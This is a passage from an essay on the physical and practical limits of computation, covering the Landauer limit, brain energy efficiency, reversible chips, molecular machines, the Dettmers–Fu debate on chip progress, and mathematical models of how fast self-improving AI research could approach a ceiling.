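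A circuit could use only 10 erasures, but it would have to undo its intermediate results, as Bennett's method does, instead of overwriting them. Davidson and colleagues present their figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a machine that reached it would have to work almost reversibly inside each multiplication.

The energy of a single switch gives a separate check. If a tenth of an H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second. It draws 700 watts, so each switch takes 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, including wires and other overheads. This is about 17,000 times the Landauer limit, or 4.2 orders of magnitude. Perfect switches in the same circuits would improve energy efficiency only by that factor. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel similarly says that computers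 dissipate thousands of kT per operation. Riedel adds that reversible logic is not worthwhile while losses are this large, because avoiding erasure would save only a tiny part of them.

Ordinary switches also need more than the Landauer limit to be reliable. An energy barrier keeps a transistor in its current state, and in the simplest model, thermal noise pushes it over the barrier with a probability of e^(−E/kT), where E is the barrier's height. If the barrier is only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, the probability is one half and the bit is useless. An H100 makes about 10²⁴ switches a day. To keep errors to one a day, the barrier must be about 55 kT, or about 80 times the Landauer limit. A conventional chip turns all that energy into heat at each switch.

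The table shows how these energy requirements reduce the headroom for 8-bit operations. The last row assumes that wires lose as much energy as transistors, as they do at the midpoints of Ho and colleagues' ranges.

| Assumptions | Limit (FLOP/J) | Headroom above 10¹³ FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures, each at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 orders of magnitude |
| 1,000 erasures, each at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 |
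| 1,000 erasures, each at 10 times the limit | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3.5 |
| 1,000 erasures, each at 100 times the limit | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 |
| The same, plus an equal loss in wires | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 |

The last row nearly matches the limit Ho and colleagues found for conventional chips, which is unsurprising because the assumptions are similar. The top two rows depend only on the Landauer limit and a count of erasures. The other three also assume that the machine wastes energy the way today's chips do.

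### How much does the brain compute?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows how to count its operations, so *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain does. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, including what the synapse learns from it. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

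Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second is probably enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The estimates are loose, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* describes an older calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who started from the energy a nerve fibre uses to pass on a signal and arrived at 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations per second.

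Dividing Carlsmith's range by 20 watts gives the brain an efficiency of 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, with a central figure of 5 × 10¹³. Rubin achieves 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP/J in FP8, so it would need about 130 watts to supply the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, between six and seven times what the brain uses. It would need only 1.3 watts at the low end of the range, less than the brain uses, and 13 kilowatts at the high end.

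The comparison makes the chip look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out memory. The brain stores what it has learned in the same synapses that process its signals, while a chip has to fetch its stored numbers from elsewhere. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), the engineer Jacob Cannell calculated that if a network the size of the brain held 10¹⁵ bits in separate memory and read all of them 100 times a second, the reading alone would take 300 kilowatts. AI companies avoid most of this energy use by running many conversations at once, so that the chip fetches each number once and uses it for all of them.

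The Landauer limit also applies to the brain, which runs on 20 watts and so can erase at most about 10²² bits a second. Riedel considers it very unlikely that a computer would need more than one FLOP to reproduce what the brain does with each erasure, so 10²² FLOP per second should be enough to match the brain. The true requirement is probably far lower, because much of the brain's energy goes into keeping cells alive rather than computing.

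### Does the brain waste energy a millionfold?

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit at its temperature. His reason was that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of nerve fibre before it can carry another signal. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes the passage to dispute it.

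Davidson and colleagues' conversion also implies a factor of roughly half a million. Their limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J is 600,000 times the central estimate for the brain. With 1,000 erasures per operation instead of 10, the factor drops to 6,000. At the ends of Carlsmith's range, either figure is 100 times larger or smaller.

Cannell argues that the brain is already within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a machine of its size, and gives three reasons. First, a reliable bit takes about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), more than 50 times the Landauer limit. Second, sending a bit along a wire or nerve fibre uses about the same amount of energy per nanometre, which adds up to about a watt for all the brain's wiring. Third, a synapse multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, which is more work than flipping a bit. Cannell estimates that doing this with 8-bit precision,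 using a varying quantity of charge as synapses do, takes about 100,000 charged particles, or between 0.1 and 1 watt across the whole brain. Cannell puts the brain's actual consumption at about 10 watts, which would leave little room to save energy.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil (2023) replied that thermodynamics requires none of these energy losses. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Moving a bit doesn't require erasing it, so it need not dissipate energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and even the energy used to set it moving can be recovered when it stops. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of with varying quantities of charge. DaemonicSigil puts the minimum energy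 for a digital 8-bit multiplication at under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's scheme. In the debate that followed, critics also calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses less energy per bit than Cannell's rule for wires allows.

Cannell replied that his limit applied to conventional machines, which throw away the energy in each bit, as brains and today's chips do. He agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". He doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical at room temperature, and said that hardly anyone was working on them.

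With that qualification, the two sides no longer contradict each other about physics. DaemonicSigil is right that the laws of nature permit something far more efficient than a brain. Riedel also thinks the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near the Landauer limit. The physicist David Wolpert says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit. Cannell's narrower claim is plausible, but it depends on synapses needing 8-bit precision and on the brain's long wiring. Cannell grants that a smaller brain with shorter wires could save more energy, up to a few orders of magnitude in all.

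### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters for whether human-level thought could run on far less energy than the brain uses. Suppose it takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, as in Carlsmith's central estimate, and that someone has written software as good as the brain's. The power required would then be:

- 130 watts on today's Rubin chips
- about 0.9 watts at Ho and colleagues' limit for conventional chips, adjusted to FP8
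- 3 milliwatts at the Landauer limit with 1,000 erasures per operation
- 0.03 milliwatts at the Landauer limit with 10 erasures per operation

So even conventional chips might eventually do the brain's work on about a twentieth of its power. This is fairly close to Cannell's view that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the conventional limit. But if that work takes 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the same chips would need about 90 watts, and the brain would still be more efficient.

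The answer matters most for a mind that is both small and very fast. Yudkowsky's brain sped up a million-fold is possible only if each operation can take far less energy than it does in a neuron. Cannell calculates that at the brain's present efficiency, such a speed-up would raise its power use to about 10 megawatts and make it hotter than the surface of the Sun.

It matters much less for whether machines can outthink people, because a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. One reply to Cannell's essay was that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Electricity is cheap enough to make this realistic. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the American industrial price that Ho and colleagues used, a machine drawing 100 times as much power as a brain would use 20 cents of electricity an hour. They calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, while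 the chip sold for $30,000. Cannell accepts that energy will not tightly constrain the first human-level AI systems, but expects it to make up a growing share of their cost.

Efficiency does determine how many such systems a given power supply can support. On the same assumptions, and ignoring the energy for memory and cooling, one gigawatt would run about 8 million human-level minds on Rubin chips and more than a billion on conventional chips at their efficiency limit.

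## Why might a computer that physics allows be impossible to build in practice?

Ho and colleagues estimate that conventional chips could still become roughly 200 times more efficient. The laws of physics allow far larger gains, but a design can obey every law of nature and still fail because its parts leak current, overheat or need tools that nobody has. Engineers have also overcome obstacles that looked like laws of nature. What happened when engineers ran into particular limits is a better guide to what can be built than the size of the gap between today's chips and the physical limits.

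### Loose and tight limits

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews limits in manufacturing, energy, space, design effort and algorithms, and how closely engineers could approach each one. A limit is tight if real machines come near enough for it to restrict what engineers can do, and loose if it is so distant that something else stops them first. Lloyd's limits are very loose. They would let Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, continue for 150 years, and a similar calculation by the physicist Lawrence Krauss would allow 600 years. The chip industry's roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20 years.

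Engineers got round one limit on how finely chips can be printed. Manufacturers print chips by shining laser light through a patterned mask and focusing it onto silicon with a lens. According to a formula by the nineteenth-century physicist Ernst Abbe, the smallest spot a lens can produce is about half the light's wavelength divided by the lens's numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light it focuses. The industry's lasers had a wavelength of 193 nanometres and its best lenses an aperture of 1.4, which gives 69 nanometres. By Markov's reckoning, these lasers should not have been able to make transistors with 65-nanometre features. Manufacturers nevertheless used them for several further generations of chips, down to the one called 14 nanometres. They distorted the pattern on the mask so that its blurred image came out in the right shape, and they printed dense patterns in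 several exposures, each of which obeyed Abbe's formula because it drew only widely spaced lines.

Markov's example of a reasonably tight limit comes from a 1988 paper by David Fisher. Suppose a task takes one processor T steps, and someone spreads it over an unlimited number of processors. In t steps, a signal can pass through at most about t processors, so the answer can depend only on processors within that distance. A flat chip has about t² of them, and each can complete t steps, so together they do at most about t³ steps of work. The task therefore takes at least the cube root of T steps, ignoring constant factors. In a solid block of processors, the same reasoning gives the fourth root. A task of a trillion steps needs at least 10,000 steps on a flat chip and 1,000 in a solid block, however many processors it has.

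Markov advises anyone who runs into a limit to look at its assumptions. Fisher's limit has held because its only assumptions are that signals have a finite speed and that processors take up space, and no manufacturing method can change either. The limit also applies in practice, since many parallel programs already spend much of their time waiting for data from elsewhere in the machine.

Engineers have largely been able to work around limits on design effort and algorithms. Nobody knows a fast method for finding the best possible layout for a chip, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, but chip designers need only a good layout. In 1999, researchers thought automated design would stop scaling at modules of about 50,000 cells (each containing one to three logic gates) because of the long wires between modules. By 2010, layout software could blend neighbouring modules together,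 so the separation mattered less. A later optimization method cut the power used by some Intel chips by 30%. But Markov warns that persistent engineering trouble with a new technology may be the first sign of a limit that nobody has yet identified.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and the extra speed cost nothing in heat. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The power a chip uses per unit of area is proportional to

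transistors per unit of area × capacitance × voltage² × clock frequency

If each dimension of a transistor shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many fit into the same area. Each has 1.4 times less capacitance and can switch 1.4 times as fast, and these two changes cancel out in the heat it produces. That heat is also proportional to the square of the voltage, so if the voltage falls by a factor of 1.4 too, each transistor produces half as much. This offsets the doubled number of transistors, and the chip gets faster without getting hotter. But if the voltage stays the same, the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

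In the mid-2000s the voltage stopped falling. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off. Lowering the voltage needed to turn the transistor on increases this leakage about tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts, so designers could not lower that voltage much further. The insulating layer inside each transistor was already only a few atoms thick. Markov recounts that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry's consensus forecast had been 10 gigahertz for the 45-nanometre generation, but the processors that appeared ran at 3 to 4.

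Between 1994 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 100 megahertz to 3.8 gigahertz. Twenty years later it was about 6 gigahertz, but it would have been more than 5,000 gigahertz if it had kept growing at the earlier rate.

Clock speeds were far below any quantum limit. At 4 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 0.25 nanoseconds. By Margolus and Levitin's theorem, the energy an H100 uses for one switch would be enough to change a state in about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, some 70 million times faster than that cycle. Hobbyists have run ordinary processors above 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium, which fits the view that heat was the main obstacle to higher speeds.

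The obstacle was still partly physical. The 60-millivolt figure comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, and it applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering an energy barrier at room temperature. Some other kinds of switch, such as transistors that rely on electrons tunnelling through a barrier, could escape it in theory, but none has replaced the ordinary transistor in leading processors. The limit is specific to one kind of device, and nobody could have predicted from the general limits on computation where clock speeds would stop rising.

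When the speed of a single chain of steps stalled, chipmakers put more processors on each chip and ran them in parallel. Total computation kept growing quickly, and modern AI depends on that growth, but programs whose steps must run in sequence gained far less. This matters for forecasts of very fast minds based on the physics of switching, because those forecasts depend on the speed of sequential steps.

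### Reversible chips after fifty years

Engineers have had much longer to make reversible computing work. Bennett showed in 1973 how to compute without erasing information, but a real circuit must also recover its energy. An ordinary chip charges a wire by connecting it abruptly to the power supply and later drains the charge away, which turns all the energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and lets the charge flow back to the supply. The slower the change, the less energy becomes heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits, explains that they also need reversible logic because the charge can flow back only along a conducting path, and no such path exists unless the circuit undoes its earlier result.

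Reversible computers need extra wires and extra steps, and they run more slowly. Hannah Earley, whose proofs about them were discussed earlier, co-founded the London company Vaire Computing to build them. As Earley told FirstPrinciples, two chips running at half speed can do the work of one for half the power, but the customer has to buy twice as many chips. Slowing down also stops saving energy beyond a certain point, because transistors leak current for as long as they are switched on.

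Markov describes superconducting circuits, built before 2014, that ran at 4 kelvin and lost less energy than the Landauer limit. Researchers apparently could not scale them to a useful size, and once refrigeration was included, they were no more practical than other cooled circuits.

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, works at room temperature and is made with a standard manufacturing process. Its logic consists only of simple circuits such as adders and shift registers, which move bits along a line. Before the chip arrived, simulations had predicted that it would recycle half its energy, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. When Vaire tested it in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire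 A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip ran at 500 megahertz, and that a conventional circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as the adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple bank of capacitors. The adder's figure matches the 30% saving.

A factor of 1.41 is about one year's improvement in conventional AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 40% annually. The comparison also makes Ice River look more competitive than it is, because Vaire built it with a 22-nanometre process that is more than a decade old. To win customers, a reversible chip must beat the best conventional chips on the market when it goes on sale. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product.

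Simulated circuits show larger savings. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) modelled small adiabatic circuits in a more modern process and found that they could use as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones, at reduced speeds. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) modelled a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next, which would be a thirtyfold saving. Ice River's measured savings fell short of its simulated ones, which is a reason to discount these numbers somewhat.

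After fifty years of theory, reversible computing has produced a working demonstration but no product, and it's hard to tell how much of the delay is due to difficulty and how much to neglect. Vaire had announced only $4.5 million of funding by July 2024, while a leading chip factory costs tens of billions. For decades nobody had much reason to spend more, because ordinary chips improved so quickly without reversible logic. Vaire says it has a "deep belief that all computation will be reversible in 15 years". Erik DeBenedictis, who runs another computing company, told Science News that Vaire is much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but has a challenge ahead.

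### Drexler and Smalley on molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler went further and argued that physics permits factories made of molecular machines. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he calculated how nanometre-scale gears, bearings and robotic arms made of diamond-like material would behave. The machines would hold reactive molecules in exact positions to build products almost atom by atom. They could also build computers. Drexler designed a computer in which sliding rods represent bits, and estimated that it could carry out about 10¹⁶ instructions a second per watt.

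The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley replied in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would need many fingers, because a reaction involves many atoms at once. The fingers are made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for them all ("fat fingers"). Atoms would also stick to the finger that moved them ("sticky fingers"). Smalley calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of material, so useful output would require machines that copy themselves in huge numbers.

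Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that a machine need not grip every atom, because two reactive molecules will react once they are brought together in the right position. The ribosome, a molecular machine in living cells, already works in a similar way when it builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. In their published exchange of 2003, Smalley accepted the example but said that such machines work only in water and cannot make materials like steel or silicon. This was partly wrong, because chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents with almost no water. But Smalley was right that no known enzyme builds anything like Drexler's diamond gears.

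The physicist Richard Jones made a different objection in *Soft Machines* (2004). At the molecular scale, everything shakes constantly and surfaces attract one another strongly. Rigid gears have to resist both effects, while the machinery of cells uses them. On this view, molecular machines are clearly possible, but successful ones may look much more like biology than a miniature factory.

Drexler's calculations gave good reason to think that many of the parts would work if someone could make them, but did not show how to make the first ones. Smalley gave good reasons to reject a machine with a finger for every atom, but no general reason why guided reactions should fail. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council found that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such manufacturing would eventually reach, and called for experiments.

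Experiments have answered parts of the dispute. In 2003, researchers in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put them back by mechanical force alone, which showed that atoms do not always stick to the finger. In 2013, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester built a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids on the way and joins them in order. Each link took about 12 hours. A ribosome makes around 20 a second, which is nearly a million times faster. Three chemists received the 2016 Nobel Prize for designing molecular machines such as motors and switches. Nobody has built the factory described in *Nanosystems* or its rod computer.

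### Deutsch's principle

The physicist David Deutsch makes a general argument that supports Drexler. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that anything the laws of nature do not forbid is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasons that if some transformation of matter were impossible however much people knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature, and it would need an explanation. The explanation would itself be a law of nature, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

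If Deutsch is right, some sequence of inventions would lead to any machine that physics permits, so the first two of the four grades of feasibility are the same. But that sequence might take more time or resources than any civilization could supply. Deutsch's principle does not exclude this, because it sets no limit on either.

For the same reason, Deutsch's claim can't be used to predict when a machine will be built or what it will cost. It applies equally to a machine that engineers could finish in five years and to one that would take them five million. Someone who accepted it in 1973 could have concluded that reversible computers were achievable, but not whether they would arrive in 1980 or 2080. In the same book, Deutsch argues that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries, because predicting a discovery in detail amounts to making it. If we don't know what knowledge is missing,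 we can hardly estimate how long it will take to find.

### What AI could speed up

One reply is that AI could find the missing knowledge much faster than people have. If we lack only the knowledge to build a machine that physics allows, progress on reversible chips might have been slow for fifty years only because few people worked on them. An AI system could run millions of copies of an engineer who specializes in them.

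There is good evidence that AI can speed up design. *'This is how AI should be used'* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI halved the usual development time for Jalapeño, a specialized chip that it designed with AI assistance. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, November 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor designed by AI agents. In tests before manufacture, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core that executes its instructions strictly in order, and 3.83 times as much on the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned for it. Cores of that kind are simple, so the tests did not compare Frostbite with the best processors on the market, and nobody has yet measured a finished chip.

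These systems remove obstacles that can be overcome by calculation. They can search through layouts, check that a circuit works as intended, and translate ordinary programs into forms that suit unusual hardware. Markov noted that little is known about the limits of design technology, so there is no formula for how much these systems could improve it. Reversible computing could benefit a good deal. Vaire's engineers designed Ice River partly by hand because they lacked automated tools for such circuits, and AI systems could write those tools or design the circuits themselves.

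Drexler's first paper on molecular machines, in 1981, proposed starting with designed proteins, and Yudkowsky imagined the same starting point in 2008. At the time, nobody could reliably design a protein to fold into a chosen shape. AI systems have since made this almost routine, and the researchers behind protein design and the structure-predicting program AlphaFold shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But nobody has yet gone from designed proteins to machines that make harder materials. This suggests that a single breakthrough in calculation would not be enough to complete every step, although systems much more capable than AlphaFold could help with more of them.

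Other knowledge comes only from experiments. An engineer cannot calculate exactly how often a new manufacturing process will leave defects, or how a new material will age, because both depend on impurities and small variations that no model fully captures. AI can choose better experiments and need fewer of them, but someone still has to make the samples and wait for the results. Once the knowledge exists, someone also has to build and pay for factories, which depends on how fast the world can add chips and power. In some cases, AI will find that a design is impractical. A thousand copies of an expert AI working on a proposed device might discover within a month that it cannot work reliably at room temperature.

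### Dettmers and Fu on the end of chip progress

Tim Dettmers thinks that even a superintelligence would find little left to improve. He is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, known for methods that let AI models run on numbers with fewer bits. In a December 2025 essay, he argued that people who expect runaway progress treat intelligence as an abstract idea and forget that computation is physical. To compute anything useful, a machine must bring together information from distant places and combine it. Smaller transistors make combining information more efficient, but they help much less with moving it.

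Dettmers gives the example of a processor's caches, small memories that keep data close at hand. The first-level and third-level caches use the same technology, but the third-level cache is much slower because it is larger and therefore farther from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Dettmers says that moving data gets harder in proportion to the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a bare wire, since a longer wire has more resistance and more capacitance. Designers avoid this by inserting amplifiers along the wire, which make the delay proportional to the distance but use power. In 2014, Markov estimated that 50–80% of all the gates in high-performance chips only passed signals along. So Dettmers and Markov agree that communication is the tighter constraint.

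Dettmers concludes from this that AI chips have almost stopped improving. He says their performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as special circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. He expects the gains from better arranging many chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also proposes a general rule that steady progress in any field requires exponentially growing resources. Improving chips used to offset that growth. Without them, he argues, AI developers would have one or two more years before further scaling became physically infeasible. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same rule, so it would fill gaps in what AI can do but not set off an intelligence explosion.

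Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and an executive at the AI company Together AI, replied within days. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could theoretically perform, systems that answer users' requests often use less than 10%, and better software could recover much of the rest. Fu also called existing models a lagging indicator, because developers had trained them on older chips and had yet to produce any on the largest new clusters. In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again stressed the time and energy needed to move data, while Fu stressed the performance that existing systems leave unused.

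The low utilization supports both of them. Arithmetic circuits sit idle partly because of poor software and partly because they are waiting for data, as Dettmers complains. According to Nvidia's specifications, Rubin can do about 800 FP4 operations in the time it takes to fetch one 4-bit number from memory. Producing one word or word fragment for one user takes two operations per stored number, a multiplication and an addition. Unless the chip serves around 400 users at once, it spends most of its time waiting, however good the software is.

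Utilization also cannot exceed 100%, so a training run that uses 20% of a chip can gain at most a factor of five, and a system at 5% a factor of 20. Gains can look much larger when the software starts out very poor. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that engineers raised the output of the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model on unchanged AMD chips 110-fold in 26 days. They started from the first version that ran at all, which produced 20 tokens (words or word fragments) a second per chip, and part of the gain came from switching to 4-bit numbers. This supports Fu's claim that software can waste most of a chip's capacity, but it does not mean that well-tuned systems can gain another factor of 100.

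The chips of 2026 support Dettmers on one point, since much of Rubin's advantage over the H100 came from using fewer bits. But memory has also improved. Rubin's delivers 22 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Rubin also draws more than three times the power, so the amount of data moved per joule has about doubled in four years. That is slow for the industry, but it is progress on data movement, which Dettmers considers the decisive constraint. Dettmers does expect some further gains from faster memory and better chip packaging.

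Transistors are still getting better too. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip technology with nearly twice the density of the 2-nanometre technology it had announced in 2021 and up to 70% better energy efficiency (Lee, 2026, *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*). The new technology stacks transistors vertically and might reach the market within five years. A 70% gain over five years is about 11% a year, much less than the 40% that Epoch AI finds for AI chips as a whole. If the gains from smaller number formats and other one-off features run out, efficiency progress could slow to roughly IBM's rate unless new designs provide further gains.

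Dettmers' timetable for AI models has proved less accurate. He had suggested that the latest models might mark a plateau, but models improved substantially during 2026. By the autumn they were helping to halve the development time of a chip and designing a new processor architecture, even though Dettmers had called such hardware nearly finished. Part of that progress came from software and larger clusters, so it doesn't refute the claim about individual chips, but it shows that AI can keep improving when chips improve more slowly.

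The essay's larger mistake is to treat the limits of one kind of machine as limits on computation. Dettmers compares AI to the human brain, which he thinks cannot grow because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to support two larger brains. Even if he is right, that limit applies to mammals, and a computer can draw more energy from the grid. The time and energy needed to move data also depend on where designers put the memory and what carries the signals. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 200-fold headroom does not show that practical limits are far off, because it leaves out the energy used to fetch data from separate memory chips. Dettmers has identified a serious practical limit on present designs, and how long it lasts depends on whether anyone, human or AI, can build a different design at a competitive price.

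## Does the height of the limit determine the speed of growth?

Suppose engineers, human or AI, could reach a ceiling a thousand times above the present level, which is ten doublings away. Loosemore considers that the first human-level AI might take five years to double its intelligence, or two months. Reaching the same ceiling would take 50 years at the slower pace and 20 months at the faster one.

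The pace can also change. When AI does the research, each doubling can be quicker than the last because the AI researchers have improved, or slower because the easy discoveries have already been made. Which effect is stronger mainly determines how much the height of the limit affects when growth reaches it.

### Growth that feeds on itself

The usual equation for this kind of growth is

dA/dt = kAᵐ

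where A is the level of AI, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent m measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on the level already reached. Ord calls this exponent r, but here r means the returns to research, which is how many times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The two numbers are related but can be very different in size.

If m is 1, growth is exponential, meaning the level grows by a constant percentage and every doubling takes the same time. If m is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If m is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in Hutter's sense.

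Going from level 1 to level L takes (L¹⁻ᵐ − 1) / ((1 − m)k) years, or (ln L)/k years when m is 1. The table gives these times for k = 1, which means the level initially rises at a rate of 100% a year.

| m | Years to a thousandfold rise | Years to a millionfold rise | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | about 1 million | never |
| 0.5 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
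| 1.05 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

When m is 0.5, a millionfold rise takes about 33 times as long as a thousandfold one. When m is 1, it takes twice as long, and when m is 2, it takes only about nine hours longer. An exponent slightly above 1 behaves much more like exponential growth than like an exponent of 2. When m is 1.05, growth would reach infinity in a finite time, but the millionfold rise still takes 70% longer than the thousandfold one.

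Equations other than power laws can also produce accelerating growth. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A, A eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord therefore warns against inferring a singularity from rising growth rates. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after could continue that pattern forever without reaching infinity.

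### Adding a ceiling

The simplest ceiling is abrupt. Growth follows the equation until it reaches the ceiling and then stops, so the times in the table are also finishing dates. A more natural ceiling slows growth gradually as the level approaches it:

dA/dt = kAᵐ(1 − A/K)

where K is the height of the ceiling. At a hundredth of that height, growth is 1% slower than it would otherwise be. At half the height it is 50% slower, and at the ceiling it stops.

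When m is 1, this gives the S-shaped logistic curve. Suppose the level at first doubles every two years. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, growth reaches half the ceiling after 20 years and 99% of it after 33. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth reaches these points after 40 and 53 years. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold therefore delays both points by 20 years.

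When m is below 1, percentage growth is already slowing, and the ceiling slows it further. When m is well above 1, growth speeds up for most of the climb and slows only near the end. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the level can rise 10,000-fold before the ceiling slows growth by 1%. Ord similarly argues that a model containing a singularity can describe growth accurately over many orders of magnitude, even if growth never becomes infinite.

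Early growth therefore reveals little about the ceiling. If the level has risen tenfold, a ceiling at a million times the starting level has changed the growth rate by one part in 100,000, and no measurement of AI progress is that precise.

### Solomonoff's series

Ord gives a simple example of growth with an exponent of 2, retelling a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Suppose AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster. When computers double in speed, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The time for n doublings is

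2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years

Ten doublings, a rise of about a thousandfold, take 3.996 years. Twenty doublings, about a millionfold, take 3.999996 years. If growth doesn't slow as it nears the limit, raising the limit from a thousandfold to a millionfold delays reaching it by 34 hours, compared with 20 years if every doubling took two years.

If the limit slows growth gradually, the level reaches 99% of a ceiling of a thousand about 15 days after the four-year mark. It reaches 99% of a ceiling of a million sooner, only 37 minutes after that mark, because the higher ceiling slows growth less on the way up.

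In this example, a higher ceiling raises the top speed of growth. When growth is fastest, the level doubles about every four days with a gradual ceiling at a thousand, and about every six minutes with one at a million. The higher ceiling also allows a much larger rise, but it barely changes the date on which the rise ends.

The later terms of the series require cycles of improvement that shrink towards zero. The twentieth doubling takes two minutes, but no factory could replace the world's chips with faster ones even every six minutes. A minimum cycle time would change the result long before that doubling. The series also assumes that each doubling needs the same amount of research. Ord notes that faster chips have required increasing numbers of researchers and amounts of capital, which would reduce the exponent.

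Solomonoff's original model has no series of this kind, but it behaves similarly. It assumes that the cost of computing halves every four years when only humans do the research, and that this rate is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there is as much AI labour as human labour, the cost halves every two years. The growth in AI labour depends on how much people spend on it and on how cheap computing has become. Combining these gives

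dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

where c is the size of the community relative to its human members, a is (ln 2)/4, and R is annual spending. An R of 1 buys AI labour equal to the entire human community in a year at the starting price. The c² term eventually dominates, so growth again has an exponent of 2.

Solomonoff took R to be 0.1, based on spending $10 million a year when an AI equivalent of the community costs $100 million. The equation then reaches infinity after about 11 years. It takes less than five years with ten times the spending and more than 21 with a tenth of it. The height of a ceiling affects the timing far less. With R at 0.1, the community reaches 100 times its original size about six weeks before the equation reaches infinity, so raising the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 times the original size would delay reaching it by at most six weeks.

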